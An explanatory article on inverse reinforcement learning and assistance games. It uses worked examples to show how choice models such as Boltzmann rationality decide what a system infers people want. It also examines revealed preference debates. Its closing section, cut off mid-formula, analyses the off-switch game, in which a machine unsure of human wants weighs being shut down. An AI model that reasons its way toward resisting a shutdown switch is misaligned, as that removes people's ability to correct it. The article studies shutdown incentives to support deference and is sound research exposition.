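# What inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games assume people want

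## What choices, statements and considered judgements say about wants

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. These methods produce a reward function, which represents the person's wants as numerical scores for states or actions. A machine can then try to maximise that function. An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and a machine share one reward function but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn what the person wants while helping.

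Learning what people want from their choices is practical because few people could write out everything they care about as a formula, while records of their choices pile up daily. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of social networking sites, which use past behaviour to select the stories, advertisements and contacts they show. But inferring a reward function from a record of choices requires a choice model, an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. The usual choice model assumes that people choose optimally apart from random noise, so whatever a person reliably chooses counts as what the person wants. That assumption largely determines the system's target, meaning what the learned reward function actually represents and what a machine that maximises it will pursue. Economists and philosophers were arguing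 over the link between choosing and wanting decades before IRL existed, and most of the distinctions needed to check a target come from their argument.

### A ride home as a reward function

A woman cycling home from work reaches a junction where she can turn onto the river path, which takes 25 minutes, or stay on the main road, which takes 18. A *state* is everything about her situation that bears on the choice, here her position at the junction and whether it is raining. An *action* is something she can do in that state, here turning or going straight on. Her *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, such as "river when dry, road when wet". A policy can also be probabilistic, as when she takes the river path on nine dry evenings out of ten. The *reward function* assigns points to states and actions. Suppose she loses one point for every minute she cycles and gets *r* points for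 riding by the river on a dry evening.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward. IRL works backwards from behaviour to a reward function. Suppose an observer sees her take the river path every dry evening and assumes that she picks the route with the higher total. Then *r* − 25 must exceed −18, so *r* is greater than 7. On wet evenings she takes the road, so a wet riverside must be worth less than 7. The observer has learned something about her tastes without asking her anything. Subtracting one point a minute mainly sets the unit of measurement, but her rides would imply nothing about *r* without the assumption that she picks the better route.

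Evans and colleagues describe the same inference in terms of probability. The observer starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to possible reward functions (they call them utility functions), and works out how likely the observed choices would be under each. This requires a choice model, most often Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely but never certain. The observer then shifts probability towards the reward functions that make the observed choices more likely.

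### Samuelson's shopper

In economics, the idea that choices reveal wants goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without utility. Economists had by then stopped treating utility as a psychological quantity, but he still found "vestigial traces of the utility concept" in their most modern work. Ten years later he proposed that an observer can infer which combinations of goods a shopper prefers by comparing what the combinations cost at different prices. He wrote that the shopper's market behaviour "reveals his preference pattern", but added the condition "if there is such a consistent pattern".

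Suppose a shopper with £10 a week buys either basket A, which holds four loaves and two cheeses, or basket B, which holds two loaves and four cheeses.

| Week | Price of a loaf | Price of a cheese | Cost of A | Cost of B | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £10 | £8 | A |
| 2 | £3 | £1 | £14 | £10 | B |
| 3 | £1 | £2 | £8 | £10 | B |

In week 1 she buys A although B would have cost less, which reveals a preference for A over B. Her purchase in week 2 is consistent with this, because she could not afford A then. In week 3 she buys B when she could have bought A for £8, which reveals the opposite preference. This breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) state in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Under this axiom, a shopper who reveals a preference for one bundle over another should not reveal the reverse at some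 other time.

Later economists extended the test to longer chains. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom (1950) also rules out cycles in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat (1967) then considered what a real observer would have, a finite list of purchases. In Demuynck and Hjertstrand's account of his theorem, a utility function that fits every purchase exists exactly when the list passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test. The theorem excludes functions that are flat anywhere, since one that scored all baskets alike would fit any list. Afriat also showed how to construct such a function from the data. As Beck notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), a programme that began by removing utility from economics thus ended with tools for deriving utility functions from choices. Economists now fit a function to observed choices and use it to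 predict new ones. IRL does much the same for behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show whether people want what they choose or keep making the same mistake. Someone who buys a packet of cigarettes every morning, whatever the price, passes because they never reverse a choice, even if buying the cigarettes is a mistake.

A failed test is also ambiguous. The shopper may have made a mistake in week 3, or grown tired of bread, or had guests who like cheese. Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell, even in principle, whether choices are consistent without appeal to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a guest who is offered a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but takes the large one when the host adds a very large slice. These choices look inconsistent, because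 the medium slice was available both times, until we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the biggest slice.

### The same choice under different beliefs

Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, was an early critic of inferring preferences from behaviour. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended that economists abandon it. The standard objection, which Beck traces to Hausman among others, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will make bad predictions about what she eats next.

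The cyclist's beliefs can greatly change what we should infer about *r* from her rides. Suppose she thinks the main road takes 30 minutes because she has not heard that last month's roadworks are over. She will then take the river path whenever *r* − 25 exceeds −30, that is, whenever *r* is greater than −5. The observer who assumed that she knew the true times concluded from the same rides that *r* was above 7, but she might somewhat dislike the riverside.

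As Beck points out, the observer can infer her beliefs from her behaviour only if her preferences are already known, and those preferences are what the observer is trying to find. Consumer theory mostly avoids this circularity by assuming that shoppers have all the relevant information about what is on offer. That assumption is tolerable for bread and cheese, but much less so for a pension or a medical treatment.

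Defenders of revealed preference can reply by treating beliefs as part of the circumstances of a choice. Preferring falafel to kebab then just means choosing falafel in circumstances that include the belief that it is falafel. The philosopher Francesco Guala rejected this reply, arguing that it brings back the psychology the theory was meant to do without. Johanna Thoma has since defended a more careful version, in which the economist describes the options as the agent believes them to be and leaves out the agent's motives. Beck argues that the recent defences fail, and the matter is still in dispute. On this point, the dispute makes little difference to someone who has to build or check a learning system, because either way somebody must supply the agent's beliefs, which choices alone don't reveal.

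### Behaviour as evidence and behaviour as definition

Discussions of revealed preference often conflate the claim that behaviour is evidence of what a person wants with the claim that what a person wants is, by definition, whatever their behaviour maximises. Hardly anyone denies the first claim, but the second is far more contentious. It is easy to slide from the first to the second because the same utility function and data can accompany either.

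Beck similarly distinguishes revealed preference as a thesis about evidence from revealed preference as a thesis about what preferences are. The evidential thesis he has in mind is strict. It says economists should consider only choices, which would exclude what people say about themselves and anything psychologists or neuroscientists find out. One can take choices as evidence without accepting that restriction.

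Serious defenders of defining a preference as a pattern of choice point to two advantages. Economists don't have to infer what lies behind the pattern, and they don't have to depend on any particular theory of the mind. Beck replies that they can keep the second advantage while still treating preferences as mental states, provided they identify those states by their causal role and leave open how they work internally. He also adapts an example of Thoma's to show what the definition misses. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary mornings but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An economist who has watched her only on ordinary mornings assigns her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function fits all the choices he has observed but is wrong about what produces them, so it incorrectly predicts that she will choose coffee before an important meeting.

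If what a person wants is defined as whatever their behaviour maximises, any reward function IRL finds that fits the behaviour is correct. A model of human error might improve predictions, but it could not bring the reward function closer to what the person wants, because under this definition their regular behaviour can never depart from what they want. If behaviour is instead evidence of what a person wants, a reward function can fit every observation and still misrepresent them, so it becomes worth asking how the person errs.

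Defenders of the definition also apply it only to "preference" as a technical term in economics. Beck remarks that an economist who uses the term this way may still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean it in the everyday sense. The technical usage does not imply that a machine helps someone by maximising the pattern in their choices.

### A daily smoker who wishes to quit

Evans and colleagues give the clearest example of the difference between the two claims: a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. They observe that a model could predict this person's behaviour very well and "might nonetheless fail to identify what this person values". The example involves three rankings.

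*Revealed preference* is the ranking that a person's choices imply. A smoker who could abstain but smokes every day has a revealed preference for smoking. *Stated preference* is the ranking the person reports when asked, and this smoker says they would rather quit. *Endorsed preference* is the ranking the person would stand by after informed reflection. If the smoker already regrets the habit, they would presumably still prefer to quit after taking time to weigh the facts about health, money and withdrawal.

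A person's statements can also differ from her considered judgement. Suppose two smokers both smoke every day and tell their doctors that they want to quit. Given a quiet week and all the evidence, the first would still want to quit. The second says it only because her doctor expects it, and after the same reflection she would decide that the pleasure is worth the risk. They behave the same way and say the same thing, but would endorse different rankings of smoking and quitting. A machine that hid their cigarettes would help the first smoker and bully the second. People also disagree about who may decide which smoker is which.

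If the first smoker's daily smoking is an error, it is a *systematic error*, meaning a departure from the person's best choice that recurs in one direction and does not average out. Random noise describes it poorly, because a person who preferred to abstain and only slipped now and then would abstain on most days, and a long record would show that preference despite the slips. Evans and colleagues list persistent false beliefs, poor planning, inconsistency over time and the framing of options among the sources of systematic errors. An observer who allows only for noise will conclude that the smoker does not much want to quit.

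A person's choices can also conflict. Many smokers pay for a course to help them stop, then buy a packet of cigarettes the next day. They make both choices freely, with the alternative available, but the choices imply opposite rankings of smoking and quitting.

### Sixty days of a viewer's choices

A small invented data set gives a numerical example of that kind of conflict. A viewer often watches a series at the end of the evening and can either watch another episode or go to sleep. On 30 nights the viewer decided on the spot, and on 30 others the viewer had decided that morning.

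| When the viewer chose | Occasions | Another episode | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night, on the spot | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| In the morning, for that night | 30 | 6 | 24 |

When asked at a calm moment, the viewer also says they want to be someone who sleeps. This is a stated preference, while both rows of the table record revealed preferences. The data contain no direct record of an endorsed preference, because nobody has taken the viewer through the evidence on sleep and given them time to think it over.

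## Reading the target from the assumed model of choice

The viewer made 30 on-the-spot decisions, 20 for another episode and 10 for sleep. What a learning system concludes from them depends on its choice model. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most current IRL algorithms assume that people choose exactly optimally, that they follow Boltzmann rationality, or that they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Each assumption comes with a formula that turns a reward function into behaviour. We can find a system's target by running the formula backwards to see which reward functions it pairs with a given record of choices.

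### Exact optimality

Ng and Russell (2000) introduced IRL in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The central quantity is the *value* of an action, meaning the reward a person gets now plus the reward they can expect later:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

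A policy is optimal if the action it picks in each state has at least as high a value as every alternative. Since R(s) is the same whatever the person does next, it drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows. Only the places the actions lead to matter. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, writes the condition as a finite list of linear inequalities in costs. In terms of rewards they are:

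(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

P_π and P_a are tables of transition probabilities under the observed policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is V calculated from R. The cyclist's "*r* is greater than 7" was an inequality of this kind. Any reward function that satisfies every inequality is a possible answer, including the one that gives zero everywhere, because under it all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added a heuristic of their own, not based on the person's behavior, that picks a reward function under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible.

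Whichever function the heuristic picks, all of the person's choices are optimal under it. An optimal policy can mix two actions in the same state only if they tie for best, so a viewer with 20 episodes and 10 early nights must, oddly, be indifferent between the two, and the same would be true if the split were 29 and 1. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which surveys IRL alongside the models economists use for repeated choices, describes this as a problem of statistical degeneracy. People in the same observed state typically make different choices, and a model of strict optimisers can't explain why.

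### Maximum entropy and the taxi drivers

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to predict taxi drivers' routes, so they needed a model that could handle imperfect behaviour. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of those counts, θ · f, and the system learns the weights θ.

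Many different probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average counts in the data. Ziebart and colleagues took the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out, on the grounds that any other would favour some routes for reasons the counts don't supply. It has the form

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Routes with equal reward are equally likely, and the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward.

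The fitting procedure adjusts θ until the routes the model expects have the same average counts as the routes in the data. If the drivers average two left turns a trip, the learned weights must make the model's expected routes average two as well. This is true whether the drivers are weighing up left turns correctly or following a habit from an old road layout.

If the drivers' true reward is a weighted sum of the counts, a learner that matches their average counts earns as much of that reward as they do, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already given a similar guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. Under either guarantee, the learner can do about as well as the person without identifying the person's true reward.

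Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and tested the model on 7,403 trips they had held back. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. This is good evidence about which routes drivers take, but it has no bearing on whether they would stand by those routes if someone showed them the alternatives.

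The viewer's nights are a small example of the same problem. A single count, equal to 1 for watching and 0 for sleeping, averages two thirds over the 30 nights. The fitted weight must satisfy e^θ / (e^θ + 1) = 2/3, which gives θ = ln 2, or about 0.69. The fit gives watching a higher reward than sleeping because the viewer watched more often.

### Boltzmann rationality and the log-odds

Boltzmann rationality applies the same exponential form to single actions:

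P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), summing over every available action b

The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that as β goes from zero to infinity, the model goes from completely random choice to perfect optimisation. Ziebart and colleagues' formula has no β because the size of the weights has the same effect.

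Papers define Q differently. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) distinguishes a version in which the person will act perfectly after the current step from one in which they will stay just as noisy. The maximum causal entropy model, which adds a bonus for unpredictability, leads to the same formula with another variant of Q. The next step of the argument holds for all these versions.

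Take two actions, a and b, that are available in the same state. Dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other cancels the sum at the bottom:

P(a | s) / P(b | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)])

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

The left side is the log-odds of choosing a over b. Rawat and Rust use the same relation, with β set to one, as the first step in recovering preferences from behaviour. Since β is positive, both sides must have the same sign, so the option a person chooses more often in a given state is better under the model. The formula therefore implies that what people usually do is what they want, without anyone having to write that assumption into the system.

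### Twenty nights against ten

The viewer's odds at night were 20 to 10, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the gap in value between watching and sleeping is 0.69 divided by β.

| β | Inferred gap in favour of watching |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.07 |

The gap stays positive for any positive β. If β is zero, the gap is undetermined, because every option would be equally likely whatever its value. A negative β would describe someone who tends to pick the worse option on purpose.

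The table shows that treating the viewer as more error-prone, by lowering β, makes the inferred preference for watching larger. This is because a very noisy chooser needs a strong preference to reach odds of two to one. Someone who lowers β because they worry about human error therefore pushes the estimate the wrong way. The nights alone also can't determine β, since the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap.

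Thirty nights is a small sample, and a viewer who didn't care either way would reach 20 or more episodes about one time in twenty. A Bayesian system could also start with a strong prior that people want their sleep. If it compares two hypotheses at β = 1, a gap of 0.69 in favour of watching and an equal gap in favour of sleep, each episode doubles the odds on the watching hypothesis and each early night halves them. After 20 episodes and 10 early nights the odds have moved by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so even a prior of a thousand to one in favour of sleep would be cancelled within the month. A prior can only delay the conclusion unless it rules out the watching hypothesis.

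### Slips and habits

The model does tolerate some errors. Suppose a second viewer prefers to sleep but watches on 10 nights out of 30 because of a cliffhanger. The log-odds then favour sleep by 0.69, so the system correctly infers that this viewer prefers sleep and treats the ten episodes as noise.

The Boltzmann formula is less suited to systematic errors. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling investors, presents it as a model of random errors. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) apply the formula to a habit. A person walks to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and so has the highest reward, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the system takes the reward as known, it treats each day's choice as independent and still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan found that in some environments this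 makes the model no better than random guessing at predicting people.

In their example the reward is fixed, but a system that is *learning* the reward can also explain the person's choice by inferring that route A is better for them. Its predictions will improve, but if the person takes route A because nobody told them about the footbridge on route B, the system has mistaken a gap in their knowledge for a preference for longer walks.

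Laidlaw and Dragan address this by applying the exponential formula to whole policies, so that a person who took route A yesterday will probably take it again today. This predicted the behavior of players in a cooking game far better than Boltzmann rationality did. But when used to infer what people want, it only reduces the problem. It still assumes that policies that collect more reward are more likely. If the reward is unknown, the method therefore still treats a route someone takes every day as probably the better one, though it gives the repeated days less weight because they all reflect one habit.

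### Values that reach beyond tonight

The gap of 0.69 is a difference in value, and value includes whatever the person expects to follow. If an episode adds *e* in enjoyment tonight and subtracts *c* through tiredness tomorrow, and we ignore discounting over a single night, then at β = 1 we can infer only that *e* − *c* = 0.69. The viewer might enjoy the episode mildly and not mind being tired, with *e* at 0.69 and *c* at zero. Or they might love the series and hate being tired the next morning, with *e* at 2.69 and *c* at 2. We can't distinguish these cases from thirty similar nights, but we could from late nights before a day off, when being tired matters little.

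The difference matters to a machine that acts on the result. If the viewer hates the mornings, a machine that helps them start the series at seven o'clock gives them the enjoyment without the tiredness, for a total of 2.69 instead of 0.69, even though the viewer may never have tried this. IRL can therefore lead to better behaviour than it learned from, because the reward attaches to consequences and a machine may be better at arranging them. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of IRL, which was built with the same hope. Google Maps learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes planned with it scored 16 to 24% higher on a global measure of route quality. If that measure rewards agreement with the routes people already take, the gain is in predicting routes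 rather than improving them, so readers who care about the target need to know how the measure works.

However, the machine can do better than the person only at pursuing what the person's choices already reflect. A viewer who hates being tired but doesn't think about it at midnight behaves exactly like a viewer who doesn't mind, so the system will set *c* to zero for both and have no reason to move the series to seven o'clock.

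Planning also makes how often someone does something a less reliable guide to its value under the model. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model makes each route equally likely, but a Boltzmann model applied at each junction gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, because it splits the traffic evenly at the first junction and again at the second.

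The same example also works in reverse, from trips to preferences. Suppose drivers take the separate route on 40% of trips and each of the others on 30%. Under the route-based model, the separate route is best because it is the most common. Under the junction-based model, the 60% of drivers who turn towards the shared stretch imply a gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41 at β = 1, in favour of the routes along it, so the most common route is the *worst* of the three. The rule from the log-odds still holds at each junction, where the more frequent turn counts as the better one. But the two standard models give opposite preferences for the same trips, so the result depends on which one the researcher chooses.

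### Where the noise comes from

Why should anyone believe the exponential formula? One answer, from Ziebart and colleagues, is that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. That is a reason for an observer to use it, and it makes no claim about what goes on in people's heads. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) offered a reason of that second sort, based on limited computation. As Cundy and Filan explain it, an agent starts with some inclination towards each action and has to spend energy to find out which actions are good. Thinking harder moves its choices further from where they started, and that costs something. Write the starting inclinations as p₀ and let the agent choose its probabilities p to maximise

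Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / p₀(a)]

The first sum is the value the agent can expect, and the second measures how far it has moved from its starting probabilities p₀. The best compromise is p(a) proportional to p₀(a) exp(β Q(a)). If the agent starts out indifferent, all the p₀(a) are equal and cancel, which leaves the Boltzmann formula. On this account, β measures how much effort the agent can put into choosing, and people who choose noisily are doing the best they can with limited time and attention.

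This argument is respectable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the agent starts out indifferent. Without that assumption, the log-odds become ln[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + β[Q(a) − Q(b)]. Suppose the viewer reaches the end of an episode already inclined to carry on by four to one, perhaps because the next one starts by itself. Observed odds of two to one for watching then mean that their limited deliberation pulled them away from watching, and at β = 1 the gap is 0.69 in favour of sleep. The derivation that people cite in support of Boltzmann rationality can thus lead to the opposite conclusion about what the viewer prefers, provided that somebody knows the starting inclination, which can't be inferred from the viewer's nightly choices.

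Economists usually attribute the randomness instead to a private shock in the person's reward that the observer can't see, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. If the shocks follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is the same formula. Rawat and Rust prefer this account and remark that it isn't clear why people should care about the randomness of their own policy. They mention a version in which the randomness reflects the cost of acquiring information, but note that it covers only one-off decisions.

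The two explanations fit the viewer's choices equally well, so a designer can't use β or the fitted gap to determine which is true. If the viewer has limited computation, the ten early nights were probably mistakes, and a helpful machine should start the next episode every time. If the viewer was responding to private shocks, such as a headache or an early meeting, all 30 choices were right, and the machine should leave the decision to the viewer.

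### Revealed preference under another name

IRL could therefore be called the economists' revealed preference with new vocabulary, and many people in the field more or less accept that description. Cundy and Filan equate the assumption that people act perfectly on their goals with the "principle of revealed preference", citing Samuelson. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's theorem directly as an IRL method. Revealed preference research has also taken up AI alignment. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses the Luce rule, a close relative of the Boltzmann formula, to work out from choices whether an AI system that decides on someone's behalf follows that person's preferences or its own. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, make the comparison as a criticism. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and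 argue that the field has largely adopted the assumption that behaviour shows what people value without considering alternatives. They count IRL among the methods involved.

Rawat and Rust give an example that could be the strongest evidence against treating an inferred reward as what a person wants, although they offer it as a warning about method. In the example, the reward of each action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For the viewer's nights this gives −0.41 for watching and −1.10 for sleeping, a gap of 0.69 again. This method fits any behaviour perfectly. The resulting reward function only restates the behaviour in different units, so saying that the person "wants" to maximise it adds nothing.

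The reply is that IRL, properly understood, treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, not as the definition of it. In Skalse and Abate's statement of the problem, somebody computes a policy from a reward function, and the observer sees only the policy. The reward exists before the behaviour and separately from it, so an inference about it can be wrong. Rawat and Rust's warning relies on this, since they object that their trivial reward differs from the true one. Skalse and Abate add that the difference can be harmless if the aim is to imitate someone, but is crucial if the aim is to learn what they want.

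This reply holds for the general framework, which doesn't require that people choose well and lets a researcher put any choice model between the reward and the behaviour. A particular system benefits from this freedom only if some possible record could lead it to infer that a person wants something they reliably fail to choose. If no record could, the system in effect equates what people want with what they reliably choose, even though the reward is described as hidden.

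For a single repeated choice, the standard models fail this test. The log-odds of the choice determine the inferred preference, and more data only make the system more confident in it. Cundy and Filan describe a traveller who crosses the city by taxi because it never occurs to them to borrow a friend's bicycle, which might be faster. A Boltzmann model that lists the bicycle among the options will infer that the traveller prefers the taxi. To avoid this, the designer has to specify in the model that the traveller didn't consider the bicycle, much as the designer in the last example had to supply the viewer's starting inclination.

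Records that cover several situations give the models slightly more flexibility. When deciding in the morning, the viewer chose sleep 24 times out of 30. If their real preference is the same at both times of day, a model with a single β has to infer it from the combined total, 34 for sleep and 26 for watching. That total slightly favours sleep, but it would favour watching if the record held more nights and fewer mornings. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary from state to state, so that a person can be sharper at some moments than at others. This seems to suit the viewer, who is presumably less sharp at midnight.

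No pair of positive β values fits both halves of the record, since one half favours watching and the other favours sleep. The best the model can do is set β to zero for one half, which treats those choices as coin tosses. A split of 20 to 10 is much closer to chance than a split of 6 to 24, so the record is about 60 times as likely if the model treats the nights as coin tosses than if it treats the other half that way. The model then concludes that the viewer wants to sleep, even though they mostly choose to watch at night.

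So a Boltzmann model can sometimes infer that a person wants something other than what they do, but the conclusion is fragile. If the viewer carries on in the same way until the record holds 200 episodes and 100 early nights, with the 30 morning decisions unchanged, the nights no longer look random. The best fit now treats the mornings as noise instead, and the model infers that the viewer wanted to watch all along. The model can represent error only as randomness, so the more reliably someone fails to do what they want, the less their behaviour looks like error.

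## Checking what an assistance game adds

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine watches a person from outside. In an assistance game, the person and the machine play the same game and share the same reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this to fix two flaws in the plan of learning a person's reward function and then having a machine maximise it. First, the machine might adopt the function as its own. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, not to get coffee for itself. Second, IRL assumes people act as though nobody were watching, which leaves out what they do to teach, such as explaining or pointing to the spare coffee. Neither fix deals with human error, so we have to check separately whether the game changes the target.

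### How the game works

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player and a probability P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of moving from state s to state s′ when the person takes action a_H and the machine takes action a_R. It also has a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each parameter θ encodes one possibility for what the person wants. For the viewer, Θ might hold two values, "watching is better" and "sleep is better". Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

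Play starts with a random draw of a state and a θ from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ and the machine does not. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The best pair of policies maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

where γ is the discount factor, as before. The machine can't observe the reward it is trying to maximise. It has a belief b, a probability for each value of θ, and when the person takes action a_H in state s it updates that belief by Bayes' rule:

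b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ)

The last term, π_H, is the person's policy. It gives the probability that a person with parameter θ would do what this person just did, and it plays the same role as the choice model in IRL.

Games in which cooperating players hold private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game θ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to simplify the problem. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players can see and gives the person a rule for what to do under each value of θ. The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard planning problem in which part of the state is hidden. With ten world states and two values of θ, the POMDP has twenty states. The machine can therefore act optimally knowing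 only the current world state and its belief about θ, without remembering how it arrived at that belief.

POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator doesn't actually exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow half of a coordinated plan. The practical alternative is to fix the person's policy, π_H, in advance and look for the machine's best response to it, which also means solving a POMDP.

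### Demonstrations that teach

The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach. In the paper's small example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the solution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

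They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steers a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode, then the robot starts from a random position and acts alone. Rewards depend on how close the robot is to three known points in one condition and ten in the other. The robot learns by maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi routes. An "expert" demonstrator collects as much reward as possible. A "teaching" demonstrator gives up some reward to follow a path that resembles what the robot would expect from someone with the true θ.

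Over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three of the paper's measures: the reward the robot lost by not knowing θ, the error in its predicted paths, and the error in the learned rewards (F > 962 and p < .0001 for each). One pair of demonstrations shows why. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was, while the teacher visited both of the good areas. In a follow-up, the robot did best when it assumed a moderately noisy demonstrator. It learned nothing when it assumed pure noise, and when it assumed near-perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

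A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment measures how much ideal teaching could help, not whether people can teach this way. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that people may find it easier to do a task nearly optimally than to teach it optimally, since a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

A person who is teaching may choose something other than what she most prefers. The person with θ at 0.49 is right to make a mixture, even though she likes it slightly less than two staples. But she departs from her preference on purpose, after working out the consequences, whereas the viewer who lets another episode run at midnight isn't trying to communicate anything.

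### The true reward and the evidence for it

In the formal definition of an assistance game, the target is θ, which is not tied to what people choose. θ could stand for what the viewer would endorse after a quiet week spent considering the evidence on sleep. This differs from defining what people want as whatever their behaviour maximises. If the viewer would endorse sleep, a machine that keeps starting episodes fails at the game, even if it predicts the viewer's behaviour well.

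But the machine can't see θ, and it updates its belief about θ only through π_H. Suppose the true θ favours sleep, which the viewer would endorse, and the machine starts with even odds between sleep and watching. If π_H is the Boltzmann policy from the earlier example, the thirty nights again bring the odds to 1,024 to one in favour of watching. The machine then starts the next episode every night because it calculates that this serves the viewer's true reward.

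Suppose the designer changes only π_H and leaves the game, the starting odds and the thirty nights the same. The designer now assumes that viewers who want sleep still watch on two nights in three, because the next episode starts by itself, and that viewers who want to watch do so on 95% of nights. The same record then favours sleep by more than 100,000 to one, and the machine turns the television off. The game defines θ as the target, but which θ the machine pursues depends on the assumed policy.

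Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many earlier IRL algorithms amount to estimating θ for a best response to some fixed human policy, such as exact optimality or Boltzmann rationality. Solving for both policies at once strengthens the assumption about how the person acts, because the solution then includes a person who does whatever is best for the pair, given θ and the machine's belief.

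### When the person holds the off switch

The assistance game is best known for the argument that a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument using a robot with three options. It can take an action that has utility U for the person, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to press the switch. The person knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it.

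Suppose the action is starting the next episode, and the machine gives a 60% chance to U = 2 and a 40% chance to U = −2. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A rational viewer allows the episode if U = 2 and stops it if U = −2, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The machine gains 0.8 by leaving the switch alone. With a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the machine thinks U could be positive or negative.

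Now let the viewer err at random, allowing the episode with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))
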